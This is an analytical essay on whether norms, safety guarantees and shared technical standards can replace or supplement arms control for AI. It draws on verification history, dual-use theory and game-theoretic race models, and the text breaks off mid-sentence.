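# Norms, Safety Guarantees and Shared Standards as an Alternative to Arms Control for AI

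## What do norms, guarantees, standards and arms control each regulate?

In arms control, states agree to limit the weapons they make, hold, test or use, usually with some way of checking that the others comply. It developed around physical things such as warships, poison gas, missiles and enriched uranium. Artificial intelligence (AI) is mostly software, built mainly by private companies and used mainly for civilian purposes, so many researchers and officials doubt that the same approach can work. They propose instead that states agree on how AI systems may behave and how people may use them, that developers support these promises with evidence others can check, and that countries test systems against common standards.

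Much of the argument concerns frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Training one takes a lot of processing power, or compute, which developers count in floating-point operations (FLOP). An open-weight model is one whose developer has published its trained parameters, so anyone with suitable hardware can run and alter it.

### The instruments

Lamberth and Scharre's *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* defines arms control broadly, covering the research, development, production, fielding and use of a weapon. The treaties it surveys apply at different stages. Non-proliferation treaties, modeled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970, apply early by keeping a dangerous technology from states that do not yet have it. The bans on anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions forbid the weapon but not the underlying technology.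 New START let the United States and Russia keep nuclear weapons up to an agreed number. Other agreements regulate only how armies may use a weapon in war. For AI, the arms-control option would be binding limits, meaning legally binding caps or bans on development or capability, such as a ceiling on the compute used in a training run.

A norm is a shared expectation about how states, companies or AI systems should behave, whether or not it is written into law. A safety guarantee is a claim about what a given AI system will or will not do, together with evidence that someone other than its maker can check. A technical standard is an agreed specification or test procedure that an assessor can use to judge a product or an organisation. Confidence-building measures are voluntary steps, such as advance notice of a military exercise, that reduce misunderstanding between rivals without changing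 their arsenals. The usual example is the Moscow–Washington hotline of 1963.

| Instrument | What it regulates | Whom it binds | What follows a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arms control treaty | Possession, numbers, testing or use of a weapon | States that join | Accusation, sanctions, withdrawal or retaliation in kind |
| Non-proliferation | Access to a capability | States without the technology, and those that could supply it | Loss of supply, sanctions |
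| Norm | Conduct | Nobody in law, unless a law repeats it | Criticism, lost trust, imitation by rivals |
| Safety guarantee | One system's behaviour | The maker or operator who gives it | Loss of permission to run the system, or a redesign |
| Technical standard | Properties of a product or organisation, and how to test them | Whoever adopts it, or must under a law or contract | A failed assessment, a lost certificate or contract |
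| Confidence-building measure | Communication between rivals | States that volunteer | Suspicion |

Verification has no row because it is a way for one party to check that another keeps an agreement, not a rule itself. States can add it to any of these instruments or leave it out.

The categories overlap more than the table shows. In *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus*, Su, Wan and colleagues (2025) suggest "arms control that focuses on behaviours and activities", such as the 1972 US–Soviet agreement on incidents at sea. That agreement set procedures for encounters between ships and aircraft without requiring either navy to give up ships. Under this usage, a rule of conduct counts as arms control, so some of the dispute over whether AI needs arms control is about what the term means. The harder disagreement is over limits on what states may build.

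### One rule in four forms

The rule that no AI system may decide to launch a nuclear weapon is a convenient case for comparing norms, guarantees, standards and arms control, because few governments would openly oppose it.

As a norm, the rule requires only that governments affirm it and expect each other to follow it. Su and colleagues call it an implicit norm among the five nuclear-weapon states that the NPT recognises (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States). The Arms Control Association's *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*, last reviewed in July 2026, describes a "broad but loose consensus" that also includes India and Pakistan. A norm can be adopted quickly and without foreign inspections of command bunkers, but its weakness is vagueness. Under a 2012 US definition, a human "in the loop" must select the target and authorise the attack,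 whereas a human "on the loop" can only stop a system that otherwise acts on its own. The nuclear-armed states have not agreed on definitions, or on whether an AI may write the recommendation that a president reads. Participants in a discussion reported in the Federation of American Scientists' (FAS) *AI x Nuclear Command, Control, and Communication* (2025) noticed the same gap.

Su and colleagues report that officials from some states without nuclear weapons object to the norm itself, because they worry that a promise of human control legitimises launches that humans order. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* argues that the pledge was easy to make because no leader would have handed the launch decision to a machine anyway. If so, the norm's survival is poor evidence that norms can stop states from doing something they want to do.

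A guarantee moves attention from the promise to the machinery. Saltini and Pan (2024), in *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop*, borrow from the regulation of civilian reactors, where the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission set a benchmark in 1986 of less than one large radioactive release per million years of reactor operation. For nuclear command they suggest keeping the risk of an accidental launch under 1 in 10,000,000 per year. The method is an event tree, which starts from something going wrong and follows each safeguard in turn. For one initiating event,

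risk per year = (how often the event occurs per year) × (chance that safeguard 1 fails) × (chance that safeguard 2 fails, given that safeguard 1 has failed) × …

and the total across all initiating events must stay below the threshold.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that an AI early-warning system reports non-existent missiles once in a hundred years, backup systems miss the error one time in a thousand, and officers who check the source data miss it one time in a hundred. If a launch follows whenever both safeguards fail, the risk is 0.01 × 0.001 × 0.01, or 1 in 10,000,000 per year. This one kind of fault uses up the whole allowance. If the officers trust the machine too much, a danger that Saltini and Pan stress, and miss the error one time in ten, the risk rises tenfold even though the same humans are still in the loop.

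The guarantee therefore covers a case that the norm permits, in which a person gives the order because a machine misled them. But it requires evidence that may not exist, because there have been few nuclear crises from which to estimate the probabilities. Saltini and Pan concede that states may find them impossible to quantify with confidence. A more modest guarantee relies on a lock, such as a permissive action link, which prevents anyone from arming or launching a weapon without the prescribed code. The Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* proposes technical talks on automated "firebreaks" that would block escalatory actions by AI in command systems. Engineers can test a lock far more easily than they can estimate a one-in-ten-million risk, but a lock doesn't prevent a false warning from persuading someone to enter the code.

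Either guarantee needs an agreed test, which a technical standard supplies. The participants in the FAS discussion knew of no process or metrics for judging proposals to put more AI into nuclear command. A standard could be prescriptive, requiring, for instance, that officers compare every AI warning with a second type of sensor. Or it could be performance-based, setting a maximum rate of false warnings and leaving the design open. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission explains the performance-based approach with the example of a skydiver whose parachute must open above 5,000 feet, by whatever device. With a shared standard, American and Chinese figures would at least measure the same thing. Each side could still keep its results secret, and a test written for today's systems may miss the faults of later ones.

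A treaty would make the rule a legal duty. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025) supports a formal, binding prohibition on AI in nuclear deployment and international validation standards for military AI. Su and colleagues discuss a narrower ban, on autonomous nuclear weapon systems. They add that it might have to cover every platform that can carry nuclear as well as conventional arms, because a state could otherwise relabel a system as conventional. A treaty can settle definitions and set up a complaints procedure. If it includes inspections, it can also give each side evidence that does not depend on the other's word.

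Inspections to verify this rule would be extraordinarily intrusive. Lamberth and Scharre note that an adversary probably could not observe the role of AI in nuclear command from outside. Inspectors would therefore need access to the system, which might teach them how to attack it, and the host could change the software after they left. Continuous monitoring would address the risk of later changes, but a routine update just before a conflict could then set off an alarm. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) argues that verification is difficult because arms control relies on physical measurements that trained experts can validate independently, and AI has no equivalent yet. A treaty containing this rule is conceivable now, but it is much harder to imagine an inspection system that nuclear rivals would accept.

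### Legal force and verification

Whether a rule is legally binding is a separate question from whether anyone can check compliance with it, so a treaty may lack inspectors and a voluntary promise may come with them.

Some regimes have both legal force and formal verification. *Governing dual-use technologies* (2024), a set of case studies of security agreements, attributes much of their effectiveness to inspection powers. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) can inspect nuclear facilities, the chemical weapons organisation can demand inspections on challenge, and the START treaties between Washington and Moscow provided for on-site inspections. The Biological Weapons Convention has legal force but no formal verification arrangements. In 2022 its members agreed to a working group whose agenda includes verification. UNIDIR (2024), the UN's disarmament research institute, describes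 this as the first explicit return of verification to the convention's agenda in 20 years. States can also verify compliance without inspectors, as the superpowers did under the SALT I and Anti-Ballistic Missile treaties by relying on their own intelligence.

Outsiders can also check how a company uses its chips without a law requiring it, if the company voluntarily discloses that use and lets them audit the records. Conversely, a national law can commit a government without letting other countries check its compliance. In the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2025, the US Congress made it policy that AI should not compromise the principle of requiring positive human action when the armed forces carry out a president's nuclear decisions. The policy gives China or Russia nothing to inspect.

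*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) compares governance, enforcement and verification to the legs of a tripod and argues that removing one risks collapse. The biological convention's record suggests that this claim is too strong. CBW Events, which reports on the convention's meetings, grants that many observers call it weak but points out that biological weapons did not become as widespread as many commentators had feared. The treaty may not be the whole reason, because arms control, according to Lamberth and Scharre, tends to succeed with weapons that armies do not value highly. They also find that an agreement's legal status has little effect on whether it lasts, and that fear of retaliation in kind matters more.

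### From "Atoms for Peace" to AI

Roberts (2019) made an early case for norms instead of an AI version of the NPT in *AI for Peace*. Roberts, a political scientist at the RAND Corporation, was answering a call for ideas from the chairs of a US national commission on AI. The title refers to President Eisenhower's 1953 "Atoms for Peace" proposal, which offered countries civilian nuclear technology within a framework meant to stop the spread of weapons. Under the NPT's principles, states without nuclear weapons do not acquire them, and nobody transfers the means to do so. Roberts thought AI code was "too diffuse and too widely available" for these principles to guide AI governance.

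He kept the bargain from the nuclear model, in which states that accepted controls would receive peaceful applications of AI, for example in agriculture and medicine. The controls would begin as norms, such as human responsibility for attacks and a working off switch. He thought conditions were unfavourable for new treaties but did not give up on inspection, which he expected to "take time to emerge", as it had for nuclear power. He acknowledged that the nuclear precedent was flawed, because India and Pakistan used technology from Atoms for Peace in their early weapons programmes.

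The nuclear comparison became more popular after that. In 2023 the founders of OpenAI proposed an international agency for superintelligence, modelled on the IAEA. *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (Klein and Patrick, 2024) reports that within a year the search for a single institution had faded, and many expected a patchwork of overlapping bodies.

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. They cover the early years of a transformative technology, strategy between rival powers, international institutions, and domestic safety regulation. Many criticise the idea of an IAEA for AI because the agency has had trouble enforcing its rules, software is harder to track than uranium, companies lead AI research, and no AI event has caused shared alarm comparable to that after Hiroshima.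 Hatz argues that an analogy can be useful even where the cases differ, because it provides a vocabulary for rivalry, makes it possible to discuss radical proposals, and draws attention to the risk of failures such as the 1946 Baruch Plan for international control of atomic energy, which the Soviet Union rejected as a way to preserve American dominance.

Two lines of work in that survey qualify Roberts's argument. Several researchers, like Roberts, turn to norms, transparency and confidence-building where formal verification looks intractable. Others focus on chips rather than code, because chips are physical and come from a concentrated supply chain. Baker's *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023) takes the second approach. It warns that states may agree on rules for AI and still struggle to verify them, but argues that hardware checks could reduce the problem to a size that nuclear inspectors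 have managed before. Wide availability of code does not rule out verification if training the most capable models still requires scarce hardware.

### Replace, supplement or prepare

Advocates of norms may mean that norms can replace arms control, supplement it, or prepare the way for it. Each of these claims needs different evidence.

Replacement, the boldest option, requires norms, guarantees and standards to restrain states without a treaty, even when a breach would bring a real advantage. Roberts comes close to this position in preferring norms to new treaties, but he hopes for eventual inspection, which puts him closer to preparation.

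The claim that norms can supplement arms control is more modest, since norms then have to cover only what binding rules cannot reach. Lamberth and Scharre think a total ban on military AI is unworkable but bans on particular applications are possible, which leaves a large area for norms to govern. Su and colleagues argue that principles on nuclear command are not enough on their own and need legal frameworks, regulatory standards, technical codes and export controls to give them effect.

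Some researchers see weaker measures as preparation for stronger ones. Klein and Patrick expect non-binding agreements to come first because treaties on many AI issues will be impossible in the short and medium term, and they think some commitments may later become binding law. Baker recommends building an incomplete verification system early, so that states can close its gaps quickly if the political will appears. In support, Lamberth and Scharre cite ancient prohibitions on poison, which helped lead to the modern bans on chemical and biological weapons, and the campaign against landmines, which probably made the cluster-munitions ban possible. These examples are all successes, however, and a norm can also remain non-binding. Saltini and Pan fear that pledges of human control, without a measurable threshold, offer only "an illusion of safety". The United States, Britain and France included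 the nuclear-launch principle in a joint paper in August 2022, but in July 2026 the Arms Control Association found no active discussions among the major nuclear-armed states on how to put it into operation or enforce it.

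## Why is arms control thought to fit AI badly?

Critics of arms control for AI argue that AI is a general capability, so inspectors have no separate weapon to count. A hospital and an army can use the same model, so a rival looking from outside cannot tell permitted work from forbidden work. Closer inspection might reveal the difference, but it would also expose much of the country's military and economy. Because a lead in AI may be very valuable, each government also has reason to cheat and to expect others to cheat. They conclude that a state that signs a treaty must either expose its secrets or trust its rival to comply.

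The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American research institute, calls it a "category error" to apply the logic of treaties that count and cap weapons to AI, because the real competition is over inputs such as compute, chip factories and talent. In the institute's journal, Dodge and Hochberg (2026) claim that China favours AI arms control because it intends to cheat. Outsiders can hardly check China's intentions, but the claims about technology are easier to test because states have tried to limit many technologies that also had civilian uses.

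### Distinguishability and integration

Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, give the fullest account of how technology limits arms control. They start from the trade-off that every agreement must reveal enough for each side to catch cheating, but not so much that it exposes weaknesses an enemy could attack. Almost every military technology is dual-use, meaning it also has civilian uses, so that label alone explains little. They look instead at two properties that vary across technologies.

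Distinguishability is how easily an outsider can tell military from civilian use. It depends on what the technology looks like, whether its military and civilian versions share a development process, how armed forces deploy it, and how quickly someone could convert one into the other. Battleships of the 1920s had heavy guns and armour that cargo ships lacked, so naval powers could check treaty limits with their own intelligence. When the two uses look alike, states need closer monitoring to detect cheating.

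Integration is how widely a country's armed forces and economy use a technology. The more integrated a technology is, the more an inspection would expose. Suppose two countries ban armed drones and let inspectors into civilian drone factories. The inspectors could learn about weaknesses in permitted drones, how many drones each country could build in a war, and which manufacturing methods a competitor might copy.

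Low distinguishability means that a deal needs more monitoring, and high integration makes that monitoring harder to accept. Where both apply, there may be no inspection that is thorough enough to trust and limited enough to accept. Vaynman and Volpe call this the "dead zone".

| | Few uses | Many uses across the armed forces and economy |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to tell military from civilian | Long-range missiles since about 1970: states had several workable ways to verify limits | Warships and aircraft: states relied on intelligence or restricted inspections |
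| Hard to tell military from civilian | Nuclear technology: states accepted intrusive inspections | Cyber weapons, drones, and space technology since about 1970: states reached almost no agreements |

Civilian and military nuclear technology are hard to tell apart, because a plant that enriches uranium for power stations can also enrich it for bombs. But nuclear technology has few uses, so an inspector at a reactor learns little about tanks or aircraft, and states could therefore admit IAEA inspectors. In 1967 West German officials worried that Soviet inspectors would steal their nuclear industry's secrets, but they did not mention any security risk beyond the nuclear programme.

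Vaynman and Volpe count biotechnology as only moderate support for this theory. The same equipment can make medicines or biological weapons, and civilian uses have multiplied since the 1950s while military uses have stayed narrow. On this theory a treaty should have been nearly impossible, yet states concluded the Biological Weapons Convention, though without verification. Chemical technology also has narrow military and wide civilian uses, but states did agree to inspections for it. The chemical industry had fewer secrets left to protect and already faced heavy domestic regulation, so governments could persuade it to accept inspections.

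Vaynman and Volpe place AI in the dead zone. They expect that any sign of a system's purpose will lie in its code, and that states will refuse to open the code to inspection because it could reveal the workings of many other systems. They conclude that efforts to control AI will face "insurmountable challenges".

Their evidence covers 24 weapons technologies since the industrial revolution. Some changed character over time, which gives 29 cases. Five cases fall in the dead zone, and only biotechnology produced an arms control agreement. The histories of single technologies are more persuasive than this count. In 1964 the United States proposed a freeze on ballistic missiles but wanted to inspect space-launch sites as well, because the Soviet space programme used the same boosters. The Soviet Union refused. By the early 1970s both countries were putting missiles in hardened silos, while space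 rockets had grown larger and flew from well-known sites. The United States dropped its demand for inspections, and the SALT agreements followed.

By contrast, a spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also sabotage it, and by the 1980s both armies and businesses depended on satellites. Talks between the United States and the Soviet Union on banning anti-satellite weapons failed three times between 1978 and 1989. Yet the two governments signed SALT II in 1979, a treaty eliminating intermediate-range missiles in 1987, and START in 1991, so hostility between them cannot explain why they agreed on missiles but not on satellites.

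This is good evidence that the two properties matter, but the forecast for AI goes beyond it. AI is not among the 24 technologies. The study leaves out technologies that only enable or improve weapons, such as electricity, and Vaynman and Volpe describe AI as an enabling technology. They excluded these technologies because states had little to gain from limiting them, so counting the absence of treaties would make the theory look stronger than it is. The same caution applies to AI. Five cases with one exception also cannot justify the word "insurmountable".

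A technology can also move between the categories, as rockets and satellites did. Shaw, Herzog and Potter (2026), in *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age*, agree that AI is hard to distinguish and deeply integrated, but conclude that states should seek restraint before armed forces adopt it more widely. Lamberth and Scharre offer some support for this view. States banned blinding lasers and seabed nuclear weapons before either became an ordinary part of an arsenal, and a ban may be easier when armies do not yet rely on a weapon. But many armies are already investing in AI, and they expect far more from it than they did from seabed nuclear weapons.

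### General-purpose models

*The GPT Dilemma* (Hickey, 2024) adapts this theory to foundation models, which are large models trained on broad data and then adapted to many tasks. The models that make a country's economy more productive also strengthen its armed forces, so states will want to use them everywhere, and each state will struggle to judge what its rivals intend. Hickey, who was at OpenAI when he wrote the paper, puts most weight on how easily a general model can be converted to military use. A narrow program that reads X-rays needs a lot of work before it is useful to an army. A general model could move from medical diagnosis to battlefield triage, or from customer service to intelligence analysis, with much less work.

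Hickey finds this ambiguity at four points:

- **Inputs.** Data, algorithms and compute serve both purposes. A cluster that runs climate models can also run military simulations. Even so, Hickey thinks compute is the most promising input for telling the uses apart.
- **Capabilities.** The more general the model, the less its abilities reveal about its purpose. Rivals also cannot know what it could do after further training on military data.
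- **Use cases.** A system that a company has tuned for commercial logistics can manage an army's supplies.
- **Deployment.** The terms on which a developer supplies the model, and to whom, affect how clearly others can see its purpose.

The argument explains why military and civilian uses might be harder to tell apart for AI than for earlier software, but converting a civilian model to military use still takes work. An army has to connect the model to its own hardware, test it under military conditions and make it work with existing systems. Each step takes time and may leave traces. Hickey adds that foundation models can search large amounts of data for signs of military activity, so they could also help states monitor rivals. He thinks the net effect is unclear. His proposals include limits on specific weapon platforms, which would apply at a stage where the military purpose is easier to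 see.

### Desirability and feasibility

Lamberth and Scharre think telling uses apart is only part of the problem, because the success of arms control depends on whether states want a limit and whether they could make it work. In deciding whether they want one, states weigh a weapon's military value against its perceived horribleness, which includes cruelty to soldiers, danger to civilians and the risk of destabilising a crisis. Nuclear weapons cause far more suffering than chemical weapons, but most states have given up chemical weapons while the nuclear powers keep their arsenals, because nuclear weapons are much more useful to them. *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control*, an earlier and longer study by Scharre and Lamberth (2022), calls military value the most important influence on whether states want a limit.

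Feasibility depends on whether states can agree on a clear line, keep to it, and verify that others do, and on how many states must take part. States' ability to keep to the line is easy to overlook. Early in the Second World War, Germany and Britain held back from bombing each other's cities. In August 1940, German bombers flew off course and hit central London by mistake. Britain bombed Berlin in reply, and the restraint collapsed.

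A ban on AI nuclear launch decisions does fairly well on desirability. A nuclear-armed state gains little by letting software start a war, and an error would be catastrophic. Only nine states have nuclear weapons, so few need to agree. Clarity is a bigger problem, because AI can influence a launch without ordering it. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* describes a Pentagon strategy for a joint command network in which AI would organise and analyse incoming data. One of the strategy's five lines of effort is to bring nuclear command into that network. If that succeeds, negotiators will struggle to define where nuclear command begins. Verification is harder still, because outsiders cannot observe what the software does.

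Target recognition, in which software identifies what a weapon should attack, does worse on almost every count. An army that finds targets faster than its enemy will be reluctant to give up the advantage. People may also disagree about how horrifying the technology is, because some officials may expect software to be more precise than soldiers. Lamberth and Scharre warn that this belief could weaken support for limits even if it is unfounded. There is no clear line between allowed and forbidden systems, because states have still not fully agreed on how to define autonomous weapons, as Transformer's *A false choice risks undermining action on autonomous weapons* reports. A system could also break the rule accidentally by misidentifying a target. Many countries would have to join an agreement because the technology is widely available, and a weapon with the forbidden software can look the same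 as one without it.

Lamberth and Scharre suggest getting around the last problem by limiting something visible instead. States worried about swarms of small anti-personnel drones could ban all armed small drones, however simple their software. Cold War treaties similarly limited whole classes of missile, not just those with nuclear warheads. But drones are also in Vaynman and Volpe's dead zone, because many military models look like civilian ones. Under such a ban, inspectors would not have to read the code, but they would still have to work out which drones carry weapons.

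### Kinetic and non-kinetic technologies

Dumbacher (2025), in *The Path of Most Resistance*, instead divides technologies into kinetic ones, which act through physical force, and non-kinetic ones, which act mainly through information. She argues that artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can match people across most kinds of work, would be non-kinetic, and that states have, "at best", made informal arrangements for such technologies. She therefore expects norms and regulation for AGI rather than arms control.

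She lists three non-kinetic technologies. States have UN expert reports and confidence-building measures for the internet, the International Telecommunication Union and its regulations for the radio spectrum, and nothing for automation. Her six kinetic technologies are aviation, chemical compounds, biological compounds, spaceflight, nuclear fission and autonomy.

The list is too short for her conclusion, and some entries contradict it. The spectrum is non-kinetic, but the Radio Regulations are a binding treaty. Autonomy is on the kinetic list, but its only entry is a political declaration. The aviation treaty, the Chicago Convention, regulates civil flying and does not limit bombers. If aviation still counts, five of the six kinetic technologies have a binding treaty, against one of the three non-kinetic ones. If the six treaties were distributed at random among the nine technologies, 19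 of the 84 possible arrangements, or about 23 per cent, would favour the kinetic list at least this strongly.

Another explanation for the pattern is that nuclear, chemical and biological weapons can kill indiscriminately and in large numbers, which makes limits on them more desirable whether or not the technology is kinetic. The record on cyber weapons supports Dumbacher, but it also matches the dead-zone theory. Her comparison makes it plausible that states will agree on norms for AI first, but it doesn't show that they could never agree on anything binding.

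### Lewis's political preconditions

The technology may matter less than whether governments want to negotiate. In *Negotiating AI Limits and Biological Weapons* (August 2026), Lewis names three conditions for any international agreement on AI. The parties must share a perception of the threat, as American and Soviet leaders did after the Cuban Missile Crisis. They must agree that they need to address it, and there must be few of them, because each additional participant makes agreement harder. Lewis adds that nothing will happen without the national leaders of the major nuclear powers, and that an agreement without China would have limited value.

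He thought China and Russia appeared unwilling to discuss the risks seriously, and that China seemed to believe it could manage them without pausing development. He also warned that Beijing might negotiate in order to slow the United States. He writes that in earlier talks on conventional weapons, China proposed thresholds that covered American weapons but not its own. Dodge and Hochberg, by contrast, write that China strongly prefers arms control. Both accounts could be right if Beijing wants limits only on other countries. Offering equal limits with inspections would be one way to find out.

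Lewis's conditions are sensible but not strictly necessary. The bans on blinding lasers and on nuclear weapons on the seabed came about without a shock like the Cuban missile crisis, though they also required less of the states that signed them. His advice to keep company leaders from negotiating as equals with states is harder to follow for AI, because companies build the systems and often understand them better than officials do. Shaw and colleagues want AI laboratories to meet with governments and weapons experts, arguing that each sees only part of the problem.

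### Countable chips, old doubts and political will

In reply to the critics, Baker argues that states can check hardware instead of code. Lamberth and Scharre add that such a regime could tolerate some smuggling. Developers train the leading models on thousands of specialised chips running for weeks, so anyone cheating would need to obtain a great many of them. The National Institute for Public Policy's own list of inputs includes compute and chip factories, both of which are physical.

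But chips have the dual-use problem too. In their study's appendix, Vaynman and Volpe rate semiconductors and high-performance computers as hard to distinguish and highly integrated, the combination that defines the dead zone. An inspector cannot tell from a chip whether it is training a weather model or a targeting system. States could avoid having to tell the difference by capping every large training run, civilian or military, but much of the burden would then fall on civilian developers. Inspections would also expose commercial and military work, unless monitors could confirm the size of a training run without seeing its contents.

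A fixed cap would also weaken over time. According to Lamberth and Scharre, the compute needed to reach a given level of performance on a standard image-recognition test halved every nine months from 2012 to 2021, a total reduction of about 4,000-fold. If other kinds of AI improved at a similar rate, states would have to keep lowering the cap. Running a finished model also takes much less compute than training it, so copies can spread beyond the reach of the cap. Counting chips could help control the training of the most capable models, but it would do little to control software in a drone or a nuclear command post.

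A second reply is that people once doubted nuclear verification too. A 2026 German-language essay in IPG-Journal makes this argument about New START, whose inspections followed decades of negotiation and covered only part of each arsenal. It suggests that states could likewise submit only their riskiest AI models for testing.

Engineers have solved verification problems that once looked very hard. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* gives the example of two Soviet missiles, the SS-20 and the SS-25, which looked identical from outside although the 1987 treaty banned only the SS-20. Experts built a detector that told them apart by the neutrons from their warheads. AI has no comparable instrument yet. Arms control also depended on more than engineering, since the SALT agreements became possible partly because missiles and space rockets had come to look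 different. Some military AI could likewise become distinguishable from civilian AI, but general-purpose models make that less likely. Testing only declared models also leaves a gap, because a state could keep its most dangerous model off the list.

The third reply is that what is missing is political will. IPG-Journal cites Huawei, the Chinese telecoms company, which in 2018 agreed to a technical review by British security authorities and offered access to its source code at a centre in Brussels. Many European countries still rejected its 5G equipment for political reasons. The example shows that technical openness may not produce trust, but a company may open its code to win customers, a reason an army does not have. *Barriers to New Arms Control Regulation on AI*, from RSIS, a research school in Singapore, argues that the major military powers do not want limits on the weapons they can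 develop and use.

The history of arms control gives this reply some support. AMC Insights (2026), published at Uppsala University, reports that nearly 40 per cent of arms control agreements have no oversight, and calls this a political choice. Governments evidently sign agreements they cannot verify. They also abandon limits on weapons they know how to count. New START expired in February 2026 without a replacement, as Shaw and colleagues note, although missiles and bombers had not become harder to inspect.

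Yet willingness to negotiate was not enough to ban anti-satellite weapons. In the late 1980s Washington and Moscow were agreeing to very intrusive missile inspections, but American officials would not accept the security risks of similar inspections for satellites. If every such refusal counts as a lack of will, the political explanation can never be proved wrong. It makes more sense to treat will and technology as connected, because high integration makes inspections riskier and governments need more political will to accept greater risks. For AI, the risks look high and, on Lewis's account, political will was weak in August 2026.

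### Objections that apply to norms as well

For technologies in the dead zone, Vaynman and Volpe suggest managing behaviour instead of limiting capabilities. States would monitor what others do rather than what they own. This largely avoids the risk that inspections expose secrets, but a state can respond only after the damage has happened. Norms can also begin with a small group of countries and change faster than treaties, so the objections about speed and numbers are initially weaker for norms.

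The difficulty of telling systems apart is a problem for norms whenever the behaviour they cover is hidden. Lamberth and Scharre propose rules for how autonomous ships should act near other vessels, and any navy could see whether a ship followed them. Other states could not see whether a country followed a norm about AI in nuclear command. Even visible good behaviour gives limited reassurance, since a software update could change it overnight.

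AI's military value is at least as much of an obstacle to norms as it is to treaties. A government that would not give up a decisive advantage under a treaty has little reason to do so for an informal expectation, and one that intends to cheat on a treaty would presumably cheat on a norm too. Unclear definitions harm both, although a treaty can specify what its terms mean.

Lewis's first two conditions apply to any norm that would require a state to give something up. Shaw and colleagues report that negotiators at the 2026 NPT review conference removed all mention of AI from the draft final document, and that the conference then failed to agree on any document. The document would not have been legally binding, so the prospect of treaty obligations or inspections does not explain the removal.

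## When do states keep a rule that nobody enforces?

Governments follow many international rules even though no court or police force makes them. How reliably they do so depends largely on what each could gain by breaking a rule while the others keep it. Game theory, the mathematical study of strategic choice, shows that a promise without enforcement is enough in some of these situations but worthless in others.

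### Coordination, assurance and the prisoner's dilemma

In a coordination problem, each side wants to do what the other does. If ships listen for distress calls on one radio frequency, a country that picks another only endangers its own crews, so nobody has to enforce the rule. Countries may still argue over which standard to choose, since each prefers the one its own companies already use, but the losers do better by adopting the agreed standard than by keeping their own. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a collection of game scenarios for testing AI models, classifies standard-setting as a coordination problem. Hotlines and naval-incident agreements largely fit this description too, because neither side gains from a misunderstanding.

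In an assurance game, also called a stag hunt or trust dilemma, both sides prefer mutual restraint, but a side that holds back alone does badly. Suppose states A and B each decide whether to race for a powerful AI system. In this invented example, each cell lists A's payoff first, then B's.

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 5, 5 | 0, 3 |
| **A races** | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

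If both hold back, neither gains by switching. The same is true if both race, so the game has two stable outcomes and one is much worse. A's best choice depends on p, the chance that B will hold back:

holding back pays 5p + 0(1 − p) = 5p

racing pays 3p + 2(1 − p) = 2 + p

If p is the chance that B holds back, A can expect a payoff of 5p from holding back and 2 + p from racing, so holding back is worthwhile once p reaches one half. If A puts p at 40 per cent, it should race. If evidence then raises the estimate to 60 per cent, A should hold back, even though nobody has threatened it. This is the strongest argument for safety guarantees between states. A could also reduce the harm from misplaced trust. If its defences raised its payoff from 0 to 1 when it holds back and B races, A would need only a one-in-three chance of B's restraint.

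The guarantee needs evidence. A state that has already decided to race gets a payoff of 3 if its rival holds back and 2 if its rival races, so it also has reason to promise restraint. Because honest and dishonest governments would both make this promise, a rival learns very little from hearing it.

One change to the table turns the game into a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose a state that races while the other holds back gets 9 instead of 3. Each state then does better by racing, whatever the other does, so both race and get 2, although both would prefer the 5 they would each get if both held back. Proof that B will hold back no longer gives A a reason to do the same, because A would get 9 by racing.

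### Which game describes AI?

Researchers disagree about which of these games fits AI. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that a race to artificial superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, is so dangerous that governments face a trust dilemma. Racing makes sense only for a government that expects its rival to race, so governments need to build enough confidence in each other to hold back.

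*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) treats the race as a prisoner's dilemma, on the grounds that governments care most about their relative position. It describes a state's security as

security = own capability − ψ × rival's capability,

where ψ is a positive number that measures the strength of the rivalry. A state that pauses for safety while its rival continues loses security at once, whereas the danger that an AI system escapes its makers' intentions lies in the future. The paper concludes that each side will cut safety work to the lowest level it can tolerate.

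The formula supports that conclusion less firmly than it seems to. If both states advance equally, each one's security changes by (1 − ψ) times the advance. When ψ is above 1, both end up less secure than if neither had moved, which is a true prisoner's dilemma. When ψ is below 1, both gain from racing, and the only reason to regret it is the risk of an accident, which the formula leaves out. So much of the dispute is about how heavily governments weigh that risk.

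*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models two states that can each race or pause, where winning the race can do the winner more harm than good. To illustrate with the payoffs above, suppose that racing against a restrained rival yields 9 if the winner keeps control of its system and 0 if it does not. If the chance of losing control is x, the expected payoff is 9(1 − x), which falls below the 5 from mutual restraint once x exceeds 4/9, or about 44 per cent. When x is 2/3, the expected payoff is 3, as in the table. A government therefore faces a prisoner's dilemma if it considers the risk small and an assurance game if it considers the risk large, even though the technology is the same.

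A single unworried government can start a race. If government A puts the risk at 60 per cent and government B puts it at 10 per cent, A would hold back if it could trust B to do the same, but B would race regardless, so A would race too. This supports Lewis's condition that the parties share a perception of the threat. It also suggests that research on how dangerous the systems are could do more to encourage restraint than another promise, provided both governments believe the results.

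Military uses of AI seem closer to the dilemma. *GT-HarmBench* includes a scenario in which a defence minister negotiates limits on autonomous strike drones with a rival. The minister's best outcome is to accelerate while the rival keeps to the limits, because that brings prestige and a decisive edge in the air. The scenario includes no risk of losing control that could cancel these gains.

### Repeated dealings and slow detection

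A prisoner's dilemma that states play only once gives them no reason to hold back. Governments deal with each other for decades, however, so each can threaten to end its own restraint if it catches the other cheating. Whether that threat is enough depends on four quantities:

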